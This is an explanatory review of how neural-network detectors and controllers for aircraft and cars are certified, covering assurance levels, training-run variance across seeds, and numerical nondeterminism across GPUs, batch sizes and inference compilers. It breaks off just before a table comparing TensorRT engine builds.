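# Repeatability and explainability of deep neural networks in safety-critical perception and control

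## What a certifier must know about a perception or control function

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a collection of examples. Car makers use these networks to find pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles in camera images. Aviation companies are developing them to find runways and other aircraft, and researchers have trained them to steer. A perception function turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and a control function turns that description into commands. Either is safety-critical if its errors can injure people.

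Certification is the process by which a manufacturer shows an authority that an aircraft and its systems meet the safety rules. The main civil authorities are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Cars follow a looser scheme. A new car model has to conform to national and international norms, but nobody certifies the individual equipment, and manufacturers adopt the main industrial standards voluntarily (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*).

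Neural networks are hard to certify for two reasons. Training the same network twice normally produces different weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the network gave a particular answer. The current rules developed around software that has neither problem.

### A camera that looks for other aircraft

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean have published a worked example that illustrates most of the issues for a certifier. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system that finds other aircraft in flight. The camera needs nothing from the other aircraft, so it supplements existing collision-avoidance equipment, which works only with aircraft that carry matching equipment.

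The camera takes 12-megapixel pictures. Conventional software cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and a neural network called a detector processes the tiles one by one. For each aircraft it detects, it outputs a box around the aircraft, a class label such as fixed-wing or rotorcraft, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker, which is also conventional software, then links the boxes from successive pictures. It opens a tentative track for a new detection, confirms the track if more detections follow, bridges short gaps by extrapolation, and deletes tracks that get no further detections. About once a second the system sends out its confirmed tracks, each with a relative position and a time to collision.

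In one version the pilot sees these tracks on a display, and in the other a flight computer receives them and flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself. Both must work in the same stated conditions, called the operational design domain: good visibility, above 300 feet, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset.

A function that uses a neural network must meet the same safety requirements as one that doesn't. For uncrewed aircraft that must avoid crewed ones, the *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* sets thresholds that apply to any architecture.

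### From hazard to assurance level

Safety engineers begin with what the function does for the aircraft and ask what happens when it goes wrong. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures. In the example, the detector may miss an aircraft or report one that does not exist. The track may arrive late, and if two aircraft are closing at 100 metres per second, each second of delay reduces their separation by 100 metres. The track may also flicker, when the tracker drops the aircraft and picks it up again as a new object, which disturbs the estimate of time to collision. The avoidance controller may command the wrong manoeuvre.

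The severity of each condition depends heavily on whether the crew knows about it. Cima and colleagues rate a total loss of the pilot's version as minor if the system warns the crew. A silent loss is major when there is no traffic nearby, and hazardous when another aircraft is on a threatening course. Misleading tracks follow the same pattern. Alerts set off by ground traffic during take-off or landing are major because they add to the crew's workload at a bad time. These ratings rest on the large assumption that pilots keep looking out as carefully as they did before they had the system. If crews came to trust the display, a silent failure would more often end in a collision.

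In the version without a pilot, losing traffic alerts when a threat is nearby is hazardous even if the system reports the loss, because other systems may not notice the threat in time.

Severity then determines how rare the condition must be. The limits in the table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large transport aeroplanes. Daedalean designed its system for smaller aircraft and helicopters, which have their own guidance, so the limits are a point of comparison. The second-to-last column gives the assurance level, which is the rigour of development and verification that the function's worst failure condition requires. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain how the levels correspond to severity and probability.

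| Severity | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Example from the traffic detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less | D | System fails and warns the pilot |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | System fails silently, no traffic near |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | System fails silently, traffic on a threatening course |
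| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | None in the pilot's version |

Level E covers functions whose failure has no effect on safety. A command that steered a pilotless passenger aircraft into other traffic, with no remaining safeguard to correct it, would meet the FAA's definition of catastrophic.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all systems together. It assumes, as a round number, that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that can each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

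Error rates per hour are easy to confuse with error rates per image. Cima and colleagues assume about six pictures a second, each split into 54 tiles, so the detector runs more than a million times an hour. If it erred on one tile in a million, it would still err about once an hour. The tracker filters out many single errors, but it helps less when errors come in runs. They tend to do so because successive pictures of the same distant aircraft look much alike.

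Cameras and power supplies fail at rates engineers can measure, but software does not wear out. A program with a mistake gives the same wrong answer whenever the triggering input occurs. Civil software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and demand more rigour at higher software levels. The FAA does not accept probabilities alone for catastrophic failures. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it relies on disciplined development to catch errors in complex systems that older methods of analysis might miss.

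A neural network is a program, but like a hardware sensor, it errs on some fraction of its inputs. Durand and colleagues would therefore give a learned function both an assurance level and a failure probability. In their sample analysis, failing to detect a runway is a major condition, which calls for level C and a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. These requirements are mild, and they depend on conventional systems around the network that bound and monitor its output. Cima and colleagues, by contrast, want a high assurance level for the network, the tracker and the check on input data taken together, and they do not accept an outside monitor as a reason to lower it.

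### How conventional software earns approval

The traffic system's rule of suppressing its output below 300 feet shows the normal procedure. The requirement fits in one sentence. A programmer implements it by comparing the measured height with 300. A tester then records that the output is suppressed at 299 feet and appears at 301.

Under DO-178C, the software standard that aviation authorities accept, the developer has to document which lines of code implement each requirement, which tests cover those lines and what the results were. This traceability also has to work backwards, because code without a requirement might do something that nobody asked for. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, stress that every line of code on board needs a requirement that justifies it.

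Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a line never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not exist. Coverage is informative because conventional code puts different behaviour in different parts of the program.

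### How engineers build a detector and a learned controller

To train an aircraft detector, people draw a box around every aircraft in a large set of images and label each box. The developers split the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing design choices, and a test set that they hold back. They choose an architecture, the sequence of operations from pixels to boxes, and start with random weights.

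Training then repeats one step, possibly millions of times. The network processes some images. A formula called the loss, written L, measures how far its boxes and labels lie from the human ones. A backward pass works out how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. One execution of the whole recipe is a training run. A number called the seed starts the random generator that supplies the initial weights, the order of the images and the random alterations that developers apply to them. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and this frozen network is what the manufacturer puts forward for approval.

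A learned controller maps observations or state estimates to control commands. In the example, it would take the tracks and return a turn or a climb. Developers can train it on recorded decisions, much as they would train a detector. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and the procedure adjusts the weights to increase a long-term reward, such as one for keeping clear of traffic without needless manoeuvres. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says this method has produced highly effective controllers for complex systems, but warns that they may behave unstably and crash. Much of the certification literature leaves out reinforcement learning. Delseny and colleagues and Vidot and colleagues both consider only training on labelled examples that ends before the system enters service, as a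 reasonable first step.

### Where the network breaks the chain

The chain already breaks at the requirement. Vidot and colleagues point out that no text or model can define every way a runway, or a distant aircraft against cloud, may look in all weather, lighting and camera conditions. Developers try to complete the specification with images instead, but no one can collect every possible input, as the National Academies note, so safety depends on the network responding sensibly to inputs that lie between its training examples.

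A neural network also lacks a traceable link from requirements to code. A detector for the example may have around 100 million weights. Nobody can name the requirement that weight 40,000,000 implements, because training set it to lower an average error. Durand and colleagues add that different inputs activate different subsets of the weights, and that people cannot match the representations in the intermediate layers to requirements. They conclude that traceability has to run through the training data. The developer can record which image entered which version of the data set, who changed its label and which requirement it serves. An auditor can inspect these records, but they do not show what the network learned from the image.

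Line coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it loses most of its value because it does not assess the weights, where the differences in behaviour lie. The network's code consists largely of loops that multiply and add, and those loops run for any input. One plain grey tile would execute almost every line but provide almost no evidence of whether the detector finds aircraft.

This also makes it harder to guard against unwanted behaviour. The National Academies cite a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. No line of its code referred to snow, so a reviewer could not have found one to remove.

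### Broken parts and wrong answers

A detector can miss an aircraft because of a random hardware fault, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in the computer's memory and corrupting a weight. It can also miss a white aircraft against a white cloud while every component works as designed. The pilot sees the same empty display in both cases, but the remedies differ. A second computer running the same network guards against the flipped bit, but it will miss the same white aircraft when given the same picture because it uses the same weights.

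The car industry has separate standards for failures and for the limits of functions that work as designed. According to Delseny and colleagues, ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic faults in hardware and software. During its revision between 2016 and 2018, experts saw that a car could violate a safety goal without any failure, because a function had limits. This led to a further standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers most errors of a trained detector. Under SOTIF, developers classify driving situations as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown, then shrink the unsafe part step by step until the estimated remaining risk is acceptable. For automatic emergency braking, they can take the rate of rear-end collisions without the system from field data and work out how many kilometres of recorded driving they need to show an improvement.

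### Reading a network and explaining it

A model is interpretable if a person can read its workings directly, as with the 300-foot rule or a short decision tree. Explainability is a broader term, which Delseny and colleagues define as the extent to which a model's behaviour can be made understandable to people. For a large network, that means producing an explanation afterwards, such as a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. This explanation may be wrong, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the network computed. Authors use these terms inconsistently, and Cima and colleagues devote part of their report to the conflicting definitions.

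Conventional code rarely needs a separate explanation, because its requirements and traces already explain each line. For neural networks, Vidot and colleagues list four people who might want one: the designer, the authority, the pilot and the accident investigator. A designer looking for a fault needs a quite different explanation from a pilot with seconds to decide. Durand and colleagues doubt that the authority needs explanations. They would judge the network by its performance, as engineers judge a piece of hardware, and keep explanation methods for debugging and for analysis after a failure. Their approach depends almost entirely on test data that represent the operational design domain.

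### Getting the same result twice

Determinism means that identical inputs and an identical internal state always give bit-identical outputs. Repeatability means that running the same procedure again under the same conditions gives the same result, and reproducibility means that another team, machine or software version also gets that result. A certifier needs to know which procedure a claim refers to, because training, inference (running the frozen network on an input) and a test campaign can differ in all three properties. A frozen network may give bit-identical outputs on one computer and slightly different ones on another.

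Delseny and colleagues describe learning as fundamentally stochastic, unlike conventional software. Durand and colleagues treat the frozen network as deterministic, since it always gives the same answer for the same image. To make a training run reproducible, they would record the data and labels, the architecture and settings, the initial weights, the seeds, and the hardware and software with their versions. For certification, they consider the finished network and a test set withheld from its developers sufficient, because the same data could produce many different networks and the authority approves only one. If they are right, a certifier can accept training that is not repeatable, provided the frozen network behaves in flight as it did in the test.

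The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, even when it follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic correctly. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. For example, the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 depends on which numbers the computer adds first. If it adds the first two, it gets 0, then adds 1 and returns 1. If it starts with −100,000,000 + 1, it rounds the exact answer, −99,999,999, to −100,000,000 because the format cannot represent it. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

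A network's computation consists mostly of long sums of this kind, though with far smaller discrepancies. Graphics processors, the usual hardware for training, spread the sums over thousands of small units. Cima and colleagues describe complex scheduling on these chips, much of which the vendors keep secret. Unless the software fixes the order, the partial sums may combine differently from one run to the next.

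The difference usually affects only the last digits of the output, but it matters when two outcomes have nearly equal scores. In one sample output from Cima and colleagues, an object scores 0.45 for both fixed-wing and rotorcraft, so a difference in the last digits can determine which label the tracker receives. In training, a small difference can grow because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

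## Training the same network many times

Training a network several times with the same recipe usually produces networks that have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Most measurements of this come from image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, because they train quickly enough for a researcher to do hundreds or even thousands of runs. A detector contains a similar network but must also place boxes, so the results apply only partly to detectors.

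### One source of randomness at a time

A training run has several sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the images, the random alterations to the images, and the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each contributes. For each source, they trained 100 networks while varying that source and holding the others fixed. They controlled the first three sources with separate seeds. The order of additions has no seed. It depends on cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of basic network operations, and they could only switch its variation on or off. Including runs that varied some sources together, they trained 700 networks.

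The networks had 14 layers and sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten classes such as aeroplane, truck and cat. After 500 passes through the 50,000 training images, they labelled about 90% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points whichever source varied. Summers and Dinneen also compared the networks in pairs and found that, on average, the two gave different labels to 10.5 to 10.7% of the test images. Each source alone produced about as much disagreement as all of them together. This was true even of cuDNN, whose variation changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003% in one test.

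Two equally accurate networks can disagree on many images. If each gets 1,000 of 10,000 images wrong, they could disagree on anywhere from none, if they make exactly the same errors, to 2,000, if they have no misclassified images in common. The measured disagreement was about 1,070 images.

### Why one bit is enough

Summers and Dinneen next looked for the smallest change that has this effect. They trained a network deterministically, then trained it again after changing the last bit of one 32-bit weight, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the images, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end of training, both had reached about 90%. Across 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change, pairs disagreed on average on 10.6% of the test images.

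Small differences grow because each training step builds on the weights from the last one. The loss of a deep network also has many low points, and two training runs that separate can settle in different ones. A linear model, which has no hidden layers, has a loss with only one lowest value. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, the two runs stayed together and every test prediction was the same. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

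This also explains why the effects of separate sources of variation do not simply sum. Any source that changes any weight, even slightly, sets off the same divergence, so further sources add little. The first phase of training is not especially sensitive either. When Summers and Dinneen kept 100 runs identical for the first 50 passes and then let one source vary, the final accuracies scattered nearly as much as when that source varied from the start.

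In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment with a different network and a slightly larger nudge, multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the nudged pairs disagreed on 5.14% of the images, and pairs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short training runs the nudge had less effect than a new seed, so the divergence takes time to develop.

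Summers and Dinneen also tried easier and harder collections: MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Error rate | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement, all sources varied | Disagreement, one bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86% | 0.05 points | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 0.26 points | 10.7% | 10.6% |
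| ImageNet | 28.1% | 0.10 points | 20.7% | 20.6% |

Disagreement rises with the error rate, and there is a mathematical reason. Take a two-class task, aircraft or no aircraft, and a group of image tiles that a fraction q of all the networks from one recipe would label "aircraft". Suppose the recipe is calibrated, which means that a fraction q of these tiles really do show an aircraft. A randomly chosen network then errs on a tile from this group with probability

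q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

where the two terms stand for false alarms and missed aircraft. Two randomly chosen networks disagree when one answers "aircraft" and the other does not, which also has probability 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.9, both rates are 18%. Jordan gives a proof for any number of classes and credits the result to Jiang and colleagues (2021). The rule is only approximate in practice. On ImageNet the networks disagree less often than they err, because they share more of their mistakes than a calibrated recipe would produce.

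A more accurate training recipe therefore also tends to give more consistent networks. A developer can use the error rate of one run to estimate how much two runs will differ.

### Fixed seeds, different networks

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues tested whether setting the seeds makes training repeatable, as many developers assume. They trained six image classifiers, running each configuration 16 times on the same type of machine with the same software, for 2,304 runs in total.

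The runs still differed when every seed was fixed. The largest network, which had 36.5 million weights and sorted images into 100 classes, ranged in accuracy from 77.3% to 80.2% over 16 such runs. Pham and colleagues identify two causes besides the order of additions. Parallel processes prepare the training images and deliver them in whatever order they finish. The library also times several algorithms for each operation at the start of a run and keeps the fastest, which can differ between runs. For five of the six networks, a statistical test did not detect a change in the variance of accuracy when the seeds were fixed, though with 16 runs it could have missed a moderate effect.

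The sixth, a small network for handwritten digits, behaved differently. With free seeds, four of its 16 runs never exceeded 20% accuracy, a failure large enough to show up in any test, while the best run reached 99.0%. No run failed this way with fixed seeds.

Differences within a single class are harder to notice. In the 16 fixed-seed runs of the largest network, accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, or from 8 to 19 of the 21 camels in the test set. Pham and colleagues point out that a car's accuracy on pedestrians could vary in the same way while its overall accuracy stayed steady.

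The camel figure is the largest gap among 100 classes and 11 combinations of software versions, and the largest gap can be dramatic even when most classes vary far less. The two networks classified those 21 pictures differently, but 21 pictures are too few to show how differently they would classify camels in general. A certifier can still conclude that accuracy on a safety-relevant class has to be measured on the submitted network itself, with a large number of images of that class.

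In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that identical training runs with fixed seeds could differ.

### Whether some runs are really better

If accuracy depends on the seed, a developer might train many networks and keep the most accurate one. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, with 30 seconds of training and testing for each. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with an average of 90.02%. Picard then ran 500 seeds for longer, and the spread stayed constant after accuracy levelled off. He concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

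Jordan disputes this with a much larger experiment and raises the most serious objection to treating seed variation as a safety problem. A test set is a sample of the images a network might be given, so a network can score well because it is better or because the sample happens to contain few of the images it gets wrong. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the training data, average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points.

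He then split the test images into two halves of 5,000 to check whether the networks that did well on the first half also did well on the second, as they should if they were really better. The top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half did no better than average on the second.

Jordan explains the pattern by treating each test image as a biased coin. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get image i wrong. If an error on one image makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely, the variance of the error rate over n test images is

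(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the fully trained networks, the independence assumption predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The assumption also fits individual pairs of images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

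The small excess of measured over predicted variance gives an estimate of how much the networks truly differ:

true variance = n/(n − 1) × (measured variance − predicted variance)

The result is a standard deviation of 0.033 points, which is what a developer would see with unlimited test images. The variance in true quality is about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores. Jordan also derives that, for a calibrated two-class recipe, the standard deviation of the test score is roughly √(error rate/(2n)), where n is the number of test images. An error rate of 2% on 10,000 images therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.1 points even if the networks are equally good. If the scatter over a few runs is much larger than this, a developer can look for a fault in the recipe.

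The spread Picard saw after accuracy levelled off fits Jordan's account equally well, since coin tosses would also produce a persistent spread. Some of Picard's range may still reflect real differences between networks. The true accuracy of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points after only four training passes, and Picard's 30-second runs ended 0.7 points below his longer ones. Unstable training recipes can also produce real differences. When Jordan adapted a large language model to a new task 1,000 times, its true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

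For a stable recipe trained to the end, one run gives a fair estimate of average performance, and searching for a lucky seed wastes computing time. Jordan's networks would make nearly the same number of errors on new images from the same distribution, but they still differ in which images they get wrong.

### Data unlike the training data

Jordan's result holds for new images of the same kind as the training images. He also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard test set and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a later collection meant to match the original. On three sets designed to differ from the training images, it was 0.179, 0.181 and 0.257 points, with the largest value on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. At that level, about one pair of networks in every 50 runs would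 differ by more than a point.

Jordan found that accuracy on the standard test set explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on any of the three shifted sets, which contain unusual images. Accuracy on drawings was also practically useless for predicting accuracy on ObjectNet, another of the shifted sets. A developer therefore cannot pick a generally robust seed from its standard test accuracy.

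This is called underspecification. Many networks fit the test data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, because the data do not determine what the network should do there. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) looked for it with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data. Networks that differed only in their seed had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on pixelated photographs. The same happened with eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training set.

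Jordan does not claim to know the cause. He points to work by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) on a much simpler model, in which behaviour outside the range of the training data depends more on the initial weights. For example, if no training image contains snow, training might barely adjust the parts of the network that respond to snow, so their random starting values could partly survive.

Average accuracy can completely hide a network's failure on rare hazards. If a hazard appears in one image out of 10,000, a network that misses it every time loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, less than a third of the standard deviation that Jordan calls small. Rare hazards are also rare in the training data, so for the network they may resemble a shifted test set more than the ordinary one. Jordan measured averages over drawings and household photographs, and a quarter of a point is a modest difference.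 A certifier cannot use his figures to estimate how much two aircraft detectors would differ on, say, a glider seen head-on against snow, but the figures are a reason to test that case separately.

### Detectors

Developers usually summarise a detector's performance with average precision. For each class, they lower the confidence threshold step by step and record the share of boxes that are correct (precision) and the share of objects found (recall). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Benchmark scores average this value over classes and over different requirements for how closely a box must fit the object.

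This averaging can keep a score steady even when individual detections change. Suppose two training runs each produce a detector that finds 950 of 1,000 aircraft. Both detectors may miss the same 50 aircraft, or they may miss 100 different ones between them, and their average precision could be the same in either case. The classifier results suggest that the actual overlap would fall between these extremes. To measure it, a developer has to compare the two detectors object by object and count the aircraft that only one of them found. This requires a second training run but no new images or labels.

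Published gains are often so small that the choice of random seed matters even for the average score. *Order Matters* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of 0.3 to 1.1 points from a new detector component, and its main tables give one score per configuration. A reader needs the spread of scores over repeated runs to judge a gain of 0.3 points.

The same work describes a source of instability that classifiers lack. Detectors of the widely used DETR family propose a fixed number of candidate boxes, often 900. During training, a matching step pairs each labelled object with exactly one candidate and treats the rest as wrong. When two candidates cover the same object with nearly equal scores, a tiny change in score can switch the pairing, so that training rewards a box it had just penalised. Wu and colleagues find this most troublesome in crowded scenes. They describe the switching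 within a single run, but two runs that differ by one bit would pass through the same near-ties and could resolve them differently.

### Learned controllers

Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop because a controller generates its own training data by acting, whereas a classifier sees the same training images whatever its weights are. A small change in the weights can make the controller turn differently and reach a different situation, which it then learns from.

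In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they looked like the results of two different methods. In *The Impact of Nondeterminism on Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) made the training of a controller fully deterministic, then reintroduced the sources of randomness one at a time. Single sources were enough to change the controller's performance substantially.

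Both studies are old by the standards of the field, and their numbers do not describe current methods. They still show why Jordan's reassurance, which depends on fixed training data and stable training, does not automatically extend to controllers. A developer can still apply his test by checking whether the controllers that do best in one set of simulated encounters also do best in a fresh set. If they do, the runs differ in real quality, and a single run is weak evidence of how well the training procedure works.

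### Making training repeat exactly

Deterministic training is possible but slower. Pham and colleagues list the steps for 2020 software. The developer fixes all seeds, prepares the images in one process so that their order cannot change, and restricts the library to deterministic algorithms. A few operations have no deterministic version on the graphics processor, so the developer has to run them on a single thread of the main processor. Running the whole training on one thread would be the simplest way to guarantee repeatability, but many networks would then take months or years to train.

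The slowdown from deterministic training is usually much smaller. Summers and Dinneen report that cuDNN's deterministic mode reduces speed by about 15%. Jordan built a training program for CIFAR-10 that produces the same network every time when its three seeds are fixed.

Exact repetition helps with debugging, because a developer can change one thing and know that any difference comes from that change. It also lets an auditor rerun the training and check that the recorded data and settings yield the submitted weights, bit for bit. If training isn't deterministic, the weights may differ even when the records are correct, so a mismatch doesn't show that the records are wrong.

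However, the deterministic recipe gives the same network only if nothing changes, and the one-bit experiments show that a tiny change is enough to produce a different one. Jordan found that using a different first batch of images, or a different numerical precision in the first step alone, had about the same effect as a new seed. Correcting one label would probably have that effect too, and so could a library update or a new model of graphics processor if it rounds differently. A manufacturer that wants to repeat a training run ten years later would have to preserve the computers as well as the data.

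### Whether only the frozen network matters

Durand and colleagues would accept training that is not repeatable, since the authority approves only the finished network. This is largely right for a single approval based on tests, because the tests measure the frozen network itself, whatever seed produced it. Jordan's results also suggest that another run would have done about as well on average. However, the test data must play no part in choosing the network. Picard's best seed scored 0.8 points above the average, and Jordan's experiment indicates that most of such a lead would vanish on new images. A developer who trains many networks and submits the one with the best test score therefore overstates its performance. Withholding the test set from developers, as Durand and colleagues already ask, prevents this.

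The argument fails when the network changes. Suppose a manufacturer adds images of aircraft against snow and retrains the network from the start. The new network will differ from the old one at least as much as two runs with different seeds do. By Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 figures, about 10.7% of test images would get a different label. If accuracy stays the same, as many images go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so up to 535 of the 10,000 test images could become errors. The network makes about 1,000 errors, so up to half of them could be new. The unchanged accuracy would not reveal these new errors, and test evidence for the old network does not simply transfer to the new one.

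A short update from the old weights would probably preserve more of the old behaviour than training from scratch. Jordan found that the later in training he slightly perturbed a network, the less its predictions differed from those of the unperturbed one, and Summers and Dinneen saw a similar decline when they introduced randomness later. The update would still change some behaviour. When Picard retrained networks on ImageNet from identical starting weights, with only the last layer new, accuracy still varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points across 50 seeds.

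Approval based on the development process is harder to justify for a neural network than for conventional software, where the compiler turns the reviewed source code into the program that runs on the aircraft. The same reviewed training procedure can produce many different networks, and in one configuration that Pham and colleagues tested, a quarter of them were useless. Good records of the data and settings are evidence about the procedure, but the authority still needs separate evidence about the particular weights.

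Training a network repeatedly is useful even if the deployed version will never change. For example, a developer can train ten networks with different seeds and compare them on the most important hazards. If their outputs differ in some situation, the training data did not determine the behaviour, and the deployed network's output depends partly on chance. The developer can then collect more images of that situation or exclude it from the operational design domain. The developer learns less from matching outputs, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as the ImageNet results show.

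## Running one fixed network under changed conditions

A frozen network can produce different outputs for the same image, because the output also depends on the processor, the software libraries and the way the software groups its work. This matters to a certifier because a manufacturer may test a network on one computer and install it on another, and because an investigator may need to recreate a decision exactly.

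### Processors and math libraries

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran fixed image classifiers with the same version of TensorFlow on 75 computers that differed in processor, number of cores or memory. A single image produced up to 26 different sets of class scores. The 64 computers that used an ordinary processor (CPU) produced 3 to 16 different results, depending on the network, but each computer repeated its own result exactly. On the 11 that used a graphics processor (GPU), 39 of 99 outputs changed when the same machine processed the same image again.

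The order of additions explains the CPU results. Newer CPUs can process more numbers with one instruction, which changes how they group a sum, and the number of cores determines how the software divides the work. On GPUs, the output also depends on how the library computes a convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. The library offers several methods, some of which introduce extra rounding errors. As in training, the software briefly times the methods at the start and keeps the fastest, so other traffic inside the computer can affect the choice. In 33 separate sessions with the same image, one NVIDIA P100 used six sequences of methods and produced four different outputs.

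The arithmetic circuits also differ between GPU generations. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give an example with 16-bit numbers. They multiply 65504, 1, −65504 and 1 by 1, 0.001, 1 and 0.001, respectively, and add the products. The exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S returns 0 because the small products are lost before the large ones cancel.

Math libraries from Intel, NVIDIA and Apple also give slightly different results for equivalent operations, as Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. Even one vendor's library can give different results on different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven matrix multiplications of the kind language models use. With NVIDIA's library, none of the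 seven gave identical bits on all three GPU types. The largest differences were a few millionths of the output's scale.

Differences this small rarely change a label. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors label an image "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gives the same label with 0.98742346. For another image, the Intel processors give "shirt" with 0.50000011 and the AMD processor gives "coat" with 0.49999996. The numerical differences are similar in size, but the two labels are almost exactly tied for the second image. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) likewise states that, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless as long as the leading label has a large margin.

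Durand and colleagues treat a frozen network as deterministic. The CPU results support this assumption for one fixed computer. The GPU results show that it can fail under default settings, so a manufacturer has to demonstrate determinism on the actual installation.

### Batch size

Software often processes several images together, in a batch, to make better use of the GPU. The batch size changes the shape of the matrices, and the library may then add the numbers in a different order.

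In *Reproducible by Seed*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran six image generators with fixed prompts and seeds. An exact rerun always gave the same picture, bit for bit, but generating the picture in a batch instead of alone usually changed it. With Emu3.5, all 100 pictures changed. HiDream-O1's pictures stayed identical in two of the three number formats tested.

Emu3.5 generates an image in about a thousand successive steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference can grow. A detector processes an image in one pass, so its outputs should differ much less. The traffic detector processes 54 tiles per image, however, and these could still go through the GPU in batches of varying size. Using the same batch size in testing and in flight would remove this source of variation.

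### Rebuilding the inference engine

Developers usually compile a trained network before installing it. The compiler merges layers, reduces the precision of the numbers and selects a fast GPU routine for each step. It produces an executable file called an inference engine. NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, normally builds the engine on the target device.

Shafi, Rai and colleagues, in *Demystifying TensorRT*, built three engines from the same weights on each of two embedded NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and AGX, and compared the labels the engines gave the same images. Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, in *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, repeated the comparison with 32-bit numbers and with a technique that makes every build use the same GPU routines. The table shows how many labels differed between each pair of engines, out of 60,000 predictions in the first study.

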